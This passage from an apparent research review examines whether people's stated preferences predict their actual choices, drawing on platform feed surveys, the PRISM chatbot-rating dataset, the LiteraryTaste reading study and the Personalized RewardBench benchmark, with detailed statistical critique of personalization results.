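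### Survey answers as a ranking signal

Several platforms already ask users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use across the industry as "far from pervasive". Very few users are surveyed about any given post, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. That correlation accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in answers, but the predictions may still improve a ranking when averaged over many posts.

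The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Workshop participants had found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Many respondents give nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. In that case, the company had decided what good answers would look like before it asked users.

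Choices can be just as sensitive to presentation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on, 0.72 percent did, and when it was on by default, 35 percent left it on. Neither figure clearly measures how many people prefer hidden like counts.

In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Users rate from 1 to 5 how closely a video fits what interests them, as PPC Land reports in *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports Meta's figure that its recommendations matched users' "true" interests 48.3 percent of the time before the surveys and more than 70 percent afterwards. If the survey answers define a true interest, this mostly shows that the system got better at predicting survey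 answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) states that engagement and retention rose too, which is more informative because the survey doesn't define those measures.

### Longer-run outcomes

A ranking change can have opposite effects on engagement in the short run and the long run. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month they were slightly more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Even a company that cared only about engagement would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the first few weeks. Still, returning to a platform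 doesn't prove that users benefit from it, since people also return to things that harm them.

Two recent field experiments measured political attitudes directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down changed how participants felt about the other party. Milli and colleagues note that demoting such posts did not reduce liking and sharing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month trial of five alternative rankings with 9,386 users on three platforms, and reports that polarization fell without a loss of engagement. A feed can evidently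 rank posts by something other than predicted engagement without losing its users' interest. But in both experiments the designers of the rankings decided which posts to promote or demote, so neither tested ranking by users' own stated preferences. Lower polarization may also benefit society more than it benefits the individual user.

Researchers have had trouble detecting effects of ranking changes on users' general well-being. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a ranking change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in well-being between users who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes usually shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Chatbot developers who train on users' approval are also uncertain whether approval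 leads to benefit. A platform would probably need a very large experiment lasting months to find out whether a feed based on ideal preferences improves people's lives, and if it measured well-being in the usual way, the outcome would still be a self-report.

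## PRISM: survey priorities compared with ratings of chatbot answers

The PRISM dataset allows a similar comparison for chatbots, because it records both what people say they want from an AI system and how they rate its answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it from 1,500 paid online participants in November and December 2023 and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). According to *PEARL* (2026), it is still the only public dataset in which the same users fill in a preference survey and give numerical ratings to several answers to one prompt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu used PRISM to test whether the survey answers predict the ratings.

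### From sliders to conversations

In the survey, which came first, participants used sliders to rate how important it was to them that an AI language model have each of eight qualities, such as producing "factual and informative responses". The sliders recorded scores from 0 to 100, which participants did not see. Participants also described their own values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave.

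Most participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something connected to their values, and two about a topic that divides people in their community or country. Up to four language models, drawn at random from 21, answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the top-rated model.

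Afterwards, participants rated how well the top-rated opening answer did on seven of the eight qualities and how much each quality mattered in choosing it. PRISM therefore has three self-reports about a quality like factuality: how important the participant said it was in advance, how well they thought one answer did on it, and how much they said it mattered in one choice. Participants also wrote feedback on each conversation in their own words.

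Kirk and colleagues found that perceptions and reasons correlated strongly for every quality except safety, but both correlated only weakly with survey priorities. They suggest several explanations. A participant who says she cares about safety may focus on other things when reading real answers, or may have said it because it sounded right. She may also care about safety but find none of the answers safe, or ask nothing that raises a safety concern.

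For some qualities, the sliders were also of little use for distinguishing one person from another. Average importance was between 87 and 90 for fluency, factuality and helpfulness, so knowing that someone wants factual answers tells us little we couldn't have guessed. Participants disagreed much more about how important it was for an AI to reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

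### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Priorities, perceptions and reasons are all self-reports. Chen and colleagues compared the priorities with the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 opening answers in 7,978 conversations.

The analysis used 12 text features computed from each answer. Seven were rough proxies for qualities in the survey. For example, the density of numbers and capitalized words stood for being factual and informative, the number of warnings and caveats for safety, and similarity in meaning to the prompt for helpfulness. The other five had no counterpart in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

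Chen and colleagues then fitted this equation:

rating = c + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error

Each x is one feature of the answer, measured relative to the other answers in the same conversation. Its weight, β, is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature. Each conversation has its own constant c, each model has its own constant m, and each position on the screen has its own constant p.

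The conversation constant accounts for differences in how people use the rating scale. Suppose a generous participant rates two answers 90 and 80, and a harsh one rates the same answers 40 and 30. The constant absorbs the 50-point difference between the participants and leaves the 10-point gap on which they agree. It also absorbs differences between easy and hard prompts. The model constant absorbs differences in general quality between models, so the features only explain why an answer was rated higher or lower than usual for that model.

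Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points. Similarity to the prompt came next at 3.69, followed by refusals and disclaimers at −2.14, lists and headings at 1.93, and coherence at 1.58. Warnings and caveats had almost no weight, at 0.05. The model and position constants alone explained 19.5 percent of the variation within conversations. Adding the seven stand-ins for survey qualities raised this to 22.6 percent, and adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1 percent.

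Length mattered this much even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing ratings. The median answer had 57 words. At that size, a longer answer may be more complete, and participants tended to see longer answers as more informative and as covering more viewpoints. The weight on length could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for content rather than a bias toward padding.

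The effect also does not appear everywhere. In Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that the longer answer was preferred in only 50.8 percent of 66,540 pairs. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), however, the preferred answers were systematically longer, although longer answers were not necessarily better on the criteria that matter for safety.

### Letting the weights depend on stated priorities

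If stated priorities guide ratings, people who care more about a quality should give more weight to the matching feature. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing each fixed weight with one that depends on the participant:

weight on feature k for participant i = β_k + γ_k S_ik

S_ik measures how important participant i rated quality k relative to the other qualities. The researchers subtracted the participant's average importance score from the score for k and divided by the participant's standard deviation, so someone who pushed every slider near the top still has a ranking of priorities. The shared weight β_k measures how much participants reward quality k on average. A positive γ_k means that participants who give k a higher priority also tend to reward it more. The corrected match in the dating studies also isolated these individual differences in stated preferences.

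For helpfulness, γ was 0.69. The average weight on similarity to the prompt was 3.69, so a participant who placed helpfulness one standard deviation higher among her priorities would have a weight of about 4.4. This was the clearest of the seven results, but it did not remain significant after correction for testing seven qualities. (It did when the researchers used the uncorrected importance scores in place of relative priorities.)

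Averaged over all seven qualities, γ was 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Chen and colleagues also shuffled the survey answers among participants 1,000 times, and the average with people's own answers was not reliably higher than the averages with shuffled answers. This average was the main test in a plan they wrote before estimating any results, and it gives no good evidence that the stated priorities guided ratings.

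### Three ways to measure a quality

A near-zero average could mean that people don't reward what they say they value, or that counting numbers and capitalized words is a bad way to measure factuality and could miss people who consistently reward it. The participants' own perceptions support the second explanation. The density of numbers and capitalized words had a standardized association of only 0.01 with how factual and informative an answer seemed, compared with 0.09 for length. Warnings and caveats were similarly unrelated to perceived safety.

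Chen and colleagues therefore tried two other measures. One combines all 12 text features, weighting each by how well it predicts participants' perceptions of the quality. The other ignores the text and uses the reputation of the model that wrote it, meaning how highly other participants rated that model on the quality. To avoid circularity, they built both measures from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also corrected the reputations for the possibility that people who value a quality see more of it.

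| Measure of the quality | Average γ, all three measures in one regression | Average γ, each measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text feature | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Text features weighted by perceptions | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Model's reputation among other participants | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Stated priorities thus had no detectable relation to ratings when the comparison used text features, but a clear one when it used models' reputations. Participants who placed fluency high among their priorities, for example, gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found well written. The 0.85 gap between reputations and text features is statistically reliable. The result for perception-weighted features falls in between but isn't reliably different from either of the others, and these features predicted perceptions poorly.

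Participants may have been responding only to general quality, because a model with a good reputation for one quality usually has a good reputation for all of them. Across the 21 models, the seven reputations had an average correlation of 0.92. To check this, Chen and colleagues removed the part that the seven reputations share, and the average γ was 0.29, still clearly above zero. When they paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, the average γ was −0.06. So the match is partly specific to the quality that the person named.

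The match was weakest for values (γ = 0.17, standard error 0.29), even though participants disagreed most about their importance. This is probably a limit of the measure, because a participant is likely to find a model fluent if other people did, but a model that reflected other people's values may not reflect the participant's own.

A chatbot's reputation also can't help a developer who uses a personalized reward model to choose between drafts from the same chatbot, because the drafts share that reputation. The result is good evidence that the sliders carry some information about what people like, but much weaker evidence that someone could use them to correctly label individual pairs of answers.

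Chen and colleagues did not test an LLM judge, which many benchmark builders use to decide which of two answers better fits a user's statement. A judge that reads both answers may track perceived factuality far better than a count of numbers does. The 0.00 in the table is therefore a reason to distrust crude labels, but it doesn't show that every label derived from a priority would fail.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

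Participants had no slider for length, but some mentioned it in their written feedback. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect comments such as "too long" or "more detail". They found that 7 percent of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24 percent asked for longer answers at least once.

These requests did predict how people rated other answers. For each conversation, the researchers calculated the share of the participant's other conversations that included a request for shorter answers, then subtracted the share that included a request for longer ones. A net share of 1, meaning a request for shorter answers every time, was associated with a length weight 6.16 points lower. When the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, the effect was smaller (3.50 points) but still clear. This makes it less likely that participants were just describing ratings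 they had already given.

Someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations would have an expected length weight of about 5.56 − 6.16/5, or 4.3, so she would still tend to rate longer answers higher, though less strongly than other people. By the same arithmetic, the expected weight would reach zero only for a participant who asked for shorter answers in about nine out of ten conversations. A benchmark that marked the shorter answer as correct for everyone who had ever asked for brevity would often contradict those people's ratings, at least for answers as short as these.

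An independent coder read a sample of the feedback and found that about three quarters of the detected requests were real, but that the detection rules had missed roughly four in five requests, including many indirect ones. Requests also had no detectable relation to the length weight in the same conversation, which is hard to explain. Part of the reason may be that participants wrote their feedback about the whole conversation, while the analysis covered only the opening answers.

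Relative priorities for the seven qualities added no detectable information about the length weight once the requests were in the model. However, the requests and priorities differed in more than how concrete they were. The requests were about length and the priority sliders were not, and participants made the requests after seeing chatbot answers but set the sliders beforehand. The result therefore doesn't establish that concrete requests are better evidence than abstract priorities. Chen and colleagues propose asking about the same qualities in both abstract and concrete form before people rate anything. Until someone does this, the safer conclusion is that answers to a question about length are better evidence of length preferences than answers to a question about factuality.

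### Reasons that match perceptions

The reasons participants gave for their choices were also a poor guide to the influence of length. The importance they gave to a quality as a reason had a standardized association of 0.03 with the matching text feature, 0.05 with length, and 0.55 with how well they thought the answer had performed on that quality. The last association was fairly specific, since perceptions of the other six qualities added little.

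So when a participant says she chose an answer because it was informative, it probably did seem informative to her, but she may not know that its length contributed to that impression. The 0.55 may overstate how accurate such reports are, because participants rated the performance and the reason one after the other, in nearly identical words, about an answer they had already chosen. A developer who wants to know whether length raises ratings has to measure length directly.

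### Stable tastes that six conversations can't reveal

A model could also skip the survey and learn each person's weights from past ratings. This requires people to differ in lasting ways, and Chen and colleagues found that they do. After rescaling the ratings to adjust for how widely each participant spread them, the researchers found an average length weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of participants prefer shorter answers. People also differed significantly in their weights for refusals, coherence, lists and headings, and the density of numbers and names.

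Yet the researchers could hardly tell which participant had which taste. They randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02 across the 12 features.

These findings are compatible, as an example with coins shows. Suppose 1,400 coins have chances of landing heads that vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each is tossed six times. The number of heads per coin would have a variance of 1.8, compared with 1.5 if all the coins were fair, and 1,400 coins are enough to detect that difference easily. But six tosses provide very little information about any one coin. The number of heads in three of a coin's tosses has a correlation of only about 0.11 with the number in the other three.

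For the feature weights, the expected correlation between halves is

r = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of people's true weights and N is the variance of the error in an estimate from half of a person's conversations. Chen and colleagues simulated data in which people differed as much as the fitted model implied, and got a correlation of 0.044 for length. That makes N about 22 times as large as V. Half a history is about three conversations, so it would take roughly 65 conversations for the error to shrink to the size of the true differences, assuming that further conversations are as informative as these. The median participant had six.

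The evidence that stable differences exist depends on the statistical model. Simulations supported it, but a method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for length that included zero.

Participants' reasons were much more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. This consistency does not show that the reasons are accurate. Someone can consistently give helpfulness as a reason without telling us which features of an answer she finds helpful.

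### Predicting choices in a new conversation

The most direct test for a personalized reward model is whether personal information improves predictions. Chen and colleagues ran it on participants with at least four conversations. Their pooled baseline used the text features, the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen. For participants whose data it had not seen, it ordered 65.8 percent of answer pairs correctly. The researchers then added personal information of various kinds:

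| Change to the pooled baseline | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add sliders, adjusting the weights on text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add sliders, combined with model reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add the participant's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
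| Add feature weights learned from the participant's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add the participant's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The largest personal gain was 0.13 points, or one more correct pair in about 770. The better pooled model gained more than eight times as much. It used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can represent interactions between features.

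Even the gain from written feedback is uncertain, because its interval barely excludes zero and the researchers did not correct the intervals for the 12 comparisons. If none of the 12 changes had a real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46 percent chance that at least one interval excluded zero.

The row for model reputations shows that a real association can be nearly useless for prediction. Survey priorities shifted the weight on a reputation by about one rating point, while the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. An adjustment that small rarely changes which answer ranks first.

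These figures come from fairly simple uses of the information. Chen and colleagues used participants' written wishes only by measuring how similar in meaning each answer was to them. If someone writes that the AI shouldn't be creative unless asked, an answer about creativity could score as similar to that wish. Zhang and colleagues' LLM judge, which read users' written requirements, gained 1.8 points on its sample of PRISM. A language model may well gain more from a statement than the 0.06 points in the table.

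The baseline was reasonably strong. In *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a pooled reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model reached 64.0 percent on PRISM pairs from new participants. That result and the baseline's come from different sets of pairs, so they don't show which model is better. Ryan and colleagues' PRISM scores are even less comparable, because the researchers kept only prompts that a language model classified as suitable for personalization and pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed.

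Feature weights learned from a participant's other conversations reduced the squared error of predicted ratings but did not improve the ordering of answers. Raj's method shows how rating error can fall without better ordering. It adjusts a pooled model's scores to each person's use of the rating scale by multiplying them by one number and adding another. This reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points but left pairwise accuracy at 68.34 percent on that test, because shifting or stretching a person's scores doesn't change their order. If a model is evaluated only on rating error, an adjustment for how generously a user rates could be mistaken for better prediction of the user's tastes.

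### Why the survey predicted so little

Poor self-insight is one possible explanation. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted help, but urgency had no correlation with their actual preferences, while the effort a task required had a correlation of 0.60. The average ranks were close, though, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so people were not badly wrong about effort. People in PRISM must also have had some self-insight, since their priorities matched the reputations of models and their requests matched the weight on length.

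Poor measures explain more of the near-zero result for text features. Even a better text feature would work less well if participants understood the survey differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could hold a firm preference and act on it, but a single measure of helpfulness would fit at most one of them. They also report inconsistent ratings in PRISM, which would limit the accuracy of any prediction, however good the survey.

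The length weight also varied with context. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose by 1.38 points with each standard deviation of prompt length. It differed as much between one person's conversations as between people. Someone who wants a full answer about abortion law and a brief one about dinner can't express that with a single slider setting. Minimum requirements may also have hidden some preferences here, as they may have in the speed-dating studies. Participants gave their chosen answers an average of 85 out of 100 for safety, the highest score for any quality, but they did not rate the safety of the rejected answers.

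Short histories are a good explanation for why past ratings helped so little, but they can't explain the slider results, because slider preferences don't have to be learned from ratings. More data may not be enough either. In Chen and colleagues' test, the gains did not clearly increase with the number of earlier conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that annotators in Community Alignment completed a median of 26 conversations. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personalization there, even among users with at least 200 pairs, although their method could miss weak preferences.

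All of these results come from crowdworkers who rated late-2023 models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 in short sessions. *PRISM-X* (2026) later brought some of these workers back to judge newer, personalized systems. The cap on answer length is probably the most serious limit on what PRISM can show about length. A person who dislikes long answers may still prefer 80 words to 40, but she might also prefer 400 words to 800, and her request for brevity would then predict her choice.

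## LiteraryTaste: sixty readers' stated tastes and their choices

In PRISM, six conversations per person were too few to reveal individual tastes. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected far more choices per person in a narrower domain. Sixty readers filled in a survey about their reading, then each chose one literary passage from each of 100 pairs.

The survey asked how much people read, why they read and which genres they enjoy. It also asked them to rate the importance of 12 qualities in a text, such as "rich characters" and "original style". Readers answered it before seeing the passages, so that the passages could not change how they described their tastes. The readers were freelancers in English-speaking countries and earned $100 for two to five hours of work.

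Each passage was about 150 words long. Most came from old novels, previews of modern fiction, an online writing forum, poems, and stories by expert writers. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1) wrote one of the passages. Three readers judged each pair.

The readers' choices agreed only slightly more often than chance, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If readers rarely answered "unsure" and chose each side about equally often, any two of them agreed on about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14, or 57 percent, of pairs. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the study didn't measure whether readers would repeat their choices. Their stated tastes also varied widely. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.18 for the importance of the 12 qualities and 0.06 for genres, so this survey distinguished between people better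 than PRISM's sliders for factuality and helpfulness did.

### Predicting a reader's next choice

Chung and colleagues divided each reader's choices into ten groups of ten. They trained a model on nine groups, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. They compared several ways of using the other 90 choices:

- **Fine-tuning** adjusts all the weights of ModernBERT-large, a language model that analyzes text, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Each reader and test group gets a separate copy, for 600 models in total.
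- **Logistic regression** starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning and style. It subtracts one passage's numbers from the other's and learns how much weight the reader gives each difference. A neural network can use the same numbers more flexibly.
- **A written profile** describes the reader's tastes in words, and a language model consults it before choosing. Chung and colleagues used the SynthesizeMe method by Ryan and colleagues, in which a language model guesses the person's choices, explains each guess and discards the explanations behind wrong ones. It then keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the person's other choices and writes the profile from it.

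They also gave OpenAI's o4-mini language model the reader's survey answers and demographic details, but none of the reader's choices. A final method predicted the weights of a logistic regression from the same information, so it could make predictions for readers whose choices it had never seen.

| Method | Information about the reader | Accuracy | Did test choices determine which version to report? |
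|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 90 choices | 75.8% | Yes |
| Neural network | 90 choices | 71.2% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | 90 choices | 62.4% | No |
| o4-mini | Profile written from 90 choices | 61.4% | No |
| o4-mini | Survey | 61.4% | No |
| Weights predicted from survey, unseen readers | Survey | 63.4% | Yes, but with larger test sets |

The main comparison is 75.8 percent for choices against 61.4 percent for stated tastes. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use and advise developers to collect choices and fine-tune a model for each reader if they have the resources. But the last column of the table casts doubt on the 14-point gap.

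### The best of ten epochs

Chung and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model for ten epochs, or passes through its training data. After each epoch, they tested it on the ten choices they had set aside, and they reported the result from the epoch with the highest test accuracy. Some of the reported accuracy is therefore luck, because this selection favors epochs that happened to do well on those ten choices.

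Guessing shows how large this effect can be. Suppose ten models choose at random, independently of each other, on ten pairs. A single model gets six or fewer right with a probability of 0.828. By a formula in *Show Your Work* (2019), the probability that the best of n independent runs scores no higher than v is the single-run probability raised to the power n. The chance that none of the ten models gets more than six right is therefore 0.828¹⁰, or only 15 percent. The average best score is

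expected best = Σ [1 − P(V ≤ v)¹⁰], summed over v = 0 to 9, ≈ 7.4 out of 10

where V is the number that one model gets right. Reporting the best of ten would thus turn pure guessing into an accuracy of about 74 percent. Averaging over 600 models would not correct this, because the selection pushes all of their scores in the same direction. The narrow margin of error around the fine-tuned result, about one point, doesn't account for it either.

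Real epochs inflate accuracy less because they are not independent. Each epoch starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a model that misjudges a pair after the fifth epoch will probably misjudge it after the sixth. If all ten epochs made identical predictions, picking the best would add nothing. The inflation therefore depends on how much the predictions vary between epochs:

| Independent models to pick from | Average best score, guessing | Average best score, true accuracy of 62% |
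|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 59% | 71% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% |
| 4 | 66% | 77% |
| 10 | 74% | 84% |

A fine-tuned model no better than logistic regression could have scored 75.8 percent at its best epoch if its ten epochs varied as much as three or four independent models. The study doesn't report how much they varied, so choosing the best epoch could explain anything from a small part of the gap between the two models to all of it.

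The effect can be substantial in real training runs. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints (saved versions of the model). The checkpoint that did best on half of the test questions beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Each half contained hundreds of questions or more. Random error in an accuracy score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so picking the best checkpoint on ten questions would probably inflate accuracy several times as much.

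Selection can also find a model that really is better. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Suo, Wang and Li, 2026) trained a separate model for each participant to recognize their emotions from brain recordings. In one experiment, increasing the number of candidate checkpoints from 5 to 80 raised accuracy by 6.24 points on the trials used for selection but lowered it by 1.24 points on other trials. However, when the training and test data came from different recording sessions, the same model kept 2.75 to 4.47 points of its gains on other trials.

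LiteraryTaste contains evidence in both directions. The neural network and logistic regression used the same embeddings. The network scored nine points higher, but only its score was the best of ten test results. Chung and colleagues also trained both methods to predict the majority verdict of each pair's three readers. These test sets had about 200 pairs, so picking the best result could add much less to the score. The network had no significant advantage on this task, even though there was far more training data, which usually favors a flexible method. This suggests that much of its nine-point lead came from picking the best result.

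The fine-tuned model still beat logistic regression at predicting majority verdicts, with 67.7 percent accuracy. The best of ten independent runs of random guessing on 200 pairs would average only about 55 percent, so most of the model's advantage over guessing must be real. Fine-tuning may well be better for individual readers too, but the margin is unknown.

The same problem affects the advice about how many choices to collect. Chung and colleagues report an accuracy of around 70 percent after fine-tuning on 15 choices, and suggest that 15 are enough for decent performance. But the best of ten independent guessers would, on average, score higher than 70 percent. A developer could find out whether 15 choices are enough by fixing the number of epochs in advance, or by setting aside some of the 90 training choices to pick the epoch. The dataset is public, so this would only require retraining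 the models.

Machine learning researchers have long used test data to choose models. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) reports that in most papers on training models to measure how similar two things are, researchers checked test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the best figure.

### Knowing the reader or knowing what readers like

Without this selection, stated tastes and choices gave about equally accurate predictions. In the fairest comparison, which uses o4-mini for both, the model scored 61.4 percent with either the survey or a profile written from 90 choices. Logistic regression on the choices scored one point higher, which is within the margin of error. The prompts allowed o4-mini to answer "Unsure", while the fine-tuned model always had to pick a passage. If those answers counted as wrong, o4-mini's scores are slightly too low for a comparison with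 the fine-tuned model.

But 61.4 percent is not a measure of how much the survey revealed about a reader. A language model already knows something about what people enjoy, and the study didn't test one on individual readers' choices without giving it any personal information. We can estimate how well it would have done. When o4-mini had no information about the readers, it predicted the majority verdict about as well as the fine-tuned model, or roughly 68 percent of the time. With 57 percent agreement between pairs of readers, all three would agree on about 36 percent of passages, and a typical reader would side with the majority about 79 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the formula for how much accuracy carries over gives

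0.68 × 0.79 + 0.32 × 0.21 ≈ 0.60

So o4-mini might have scored about 60 percent without the survey, and perhaps a little more, because pairs with an obvious favorite are easier to predict. Using each reader's own survey could have improved its accuracy by a percentage point or less.

In pairs of human and AI writing, only six of the 60 readers chose the human passage more often. A model could use this shared taste to do fairly well on these pairs by always picking the AI passage.

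The 63.4 percent accuracy for unseen readers is open to the same doubt. The method starts with weights shared by all readers, then adds a small adjustment based on the survey. Chung and colleagues didn't report the method's accuracy without the adjustment, so the shared weights may account for most of it. Since three readers judged each pair, the training data may also have included other readers' verdicts on the test pairs.

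Choice-based methods can learn shared tastes too, so only a score above about 69 percent would show that a model had learned individual tastes. If the same share q of readers prefers the more popular passage in every pair, two readers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 57 percent when q is about 0.69. A pooled model that always picked the popular passage would then be right 69 percent of the time, or less often if some pairs were more divisive than others. The fine-tuned model's 75.8 percent would exceed that threshold if it held up in a proper test. No method whose score was obtained without selection on test data reached it.

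### Adding the survey to the choices

Chung and colleagues gave o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 five of a reader's choices, with and without the reader's survey answers and demographics, in otherwise identical prompts. Adding the survey and demographics raised accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. This is the better evidence that stated tastes carry some information, though the gains are small and demographics may be responsible for some of them.

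Adding choices to the survey did not improve predictions. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 59.2 percent when o4-mini received five choices as well as the survey, and Claude Sonnet 4 also lost about two points. With both the survey and the profile written from 90 choices, o4-mini scored 61.3 percent, almost the same as with either alone. Chung and colleagues suggest that the two sources may contradict each other, or that the examples confused the models. The second explanation seems more likely for the five-choice prompts, because a few examples also made the models worse at predicting majority verdicts, where there was no survey to contradict.

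Training a single model on everyone's survey answers and choices worked even less well, but for reasons that have little to do with stated tastes. The fine-tuned version reached only 54.9 percent on its own training data, so it had barely learned anything. The logistic regression could not have used the survey properly, because it adds up the contributions of its inputs and a reader's survey answers are the same for both passages in a pair. Those answers can make the model favor whichever passage comes first, but they can't make it give more weight to suspense for a reader who likes thrillers. The method that predicted weights from the survey could do this, which may be part of why it performed better.

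The survey may also have asked the wrong questions for this test. A reader who values a "surprising plot" can't find much of one in 150 words, and her reasons for reading don't help much in predicting which of two paragraphs she will prefer. Chen and colleagues interpret the weak result in light of their own finding that the gap between statements and choices depends partly on what researchers compare. Readers' statements and choices did agree somewhat where the survey and the passages concerned the same thing. In one group of nine readers with similar choices, all nine had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers, and the group tended to choose suspenseful passages. This evidence is only anecdotal, because Chung and colleagues found it by looking through many survey answers for each group. A stronger test would ask readers beforehand about things a short passage can show, such as dialogue,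 imagery or sentence length.

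## Personalized RewardBench: a benchmark built from users' written needs

LiteraryTaste's readers described their tastes in general terms before they saw any passages. People who post questions on internet forums often write something more specific, such as a few paragraphs about their situation and what they want to know. Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, turns such posts into 2,830 test items for reward models. Each item contains a user's question, an answer written to meet the needs described in the post, and one written to leave them unmet.

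A need stated this way is probably a better guide to what the person would like than PRISM's sliders were, because it concerns the question being asked and the person wrote it to get a useful reply. But none of the users saw the two answers, so nobody knows how often they would have picked the one labeled as correct.

### From a post to a pair of answers

Salemi and Zamani (2025) built the underlying dataset, described in *LaMP-QA*, from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treat a post's headline as the question, its body as a statement of the user's needs, and the user's earlier posts as a profile. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, removed factual questions with one right answer for everybody and posts with too little detail. It then extracted a rubric from each remaining post, a list of criteria that an answer must meet to score as good for that user. The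 model also had to identify the passage in the post that supported each criterion and explain why the criterion mattered to the user.

One post comes from a parent in India who wants to introduce English to a 21-month-old growing up with two other languages. Some of the seven criteria are things the parent directly requests, such as effective ways to introduce English. Others are background facts that a good answer should take into account, such as daycare closures during the pandemic.

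Two annotators each rated how completely the rubrics for 100 sampled questions covered the important needs in the posts. The average rating was 4.9 out of 5, and the annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87. The scale measures only completeness, so a rubric padded with things the user didn't care about could still get a 5. The users themselves took no part. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that the person who asked would be the most reliable evaluator, but consider it impractical, and often impossible, to get feedback from the same person across studies. They also point out that users may leave out some of their needs or be unaware of them.

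Ma and colleagues present the first item in their "Society & Culture" category as an example, and say they did not hand-pick it. The question is "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric has five criteria:

- how the supervisor's guidance affects the student's motivation
- a comparison of the proposed methodologies
- communication with the supervisor
- a middle ground or alternative approach
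- the effect on productivity and data collection

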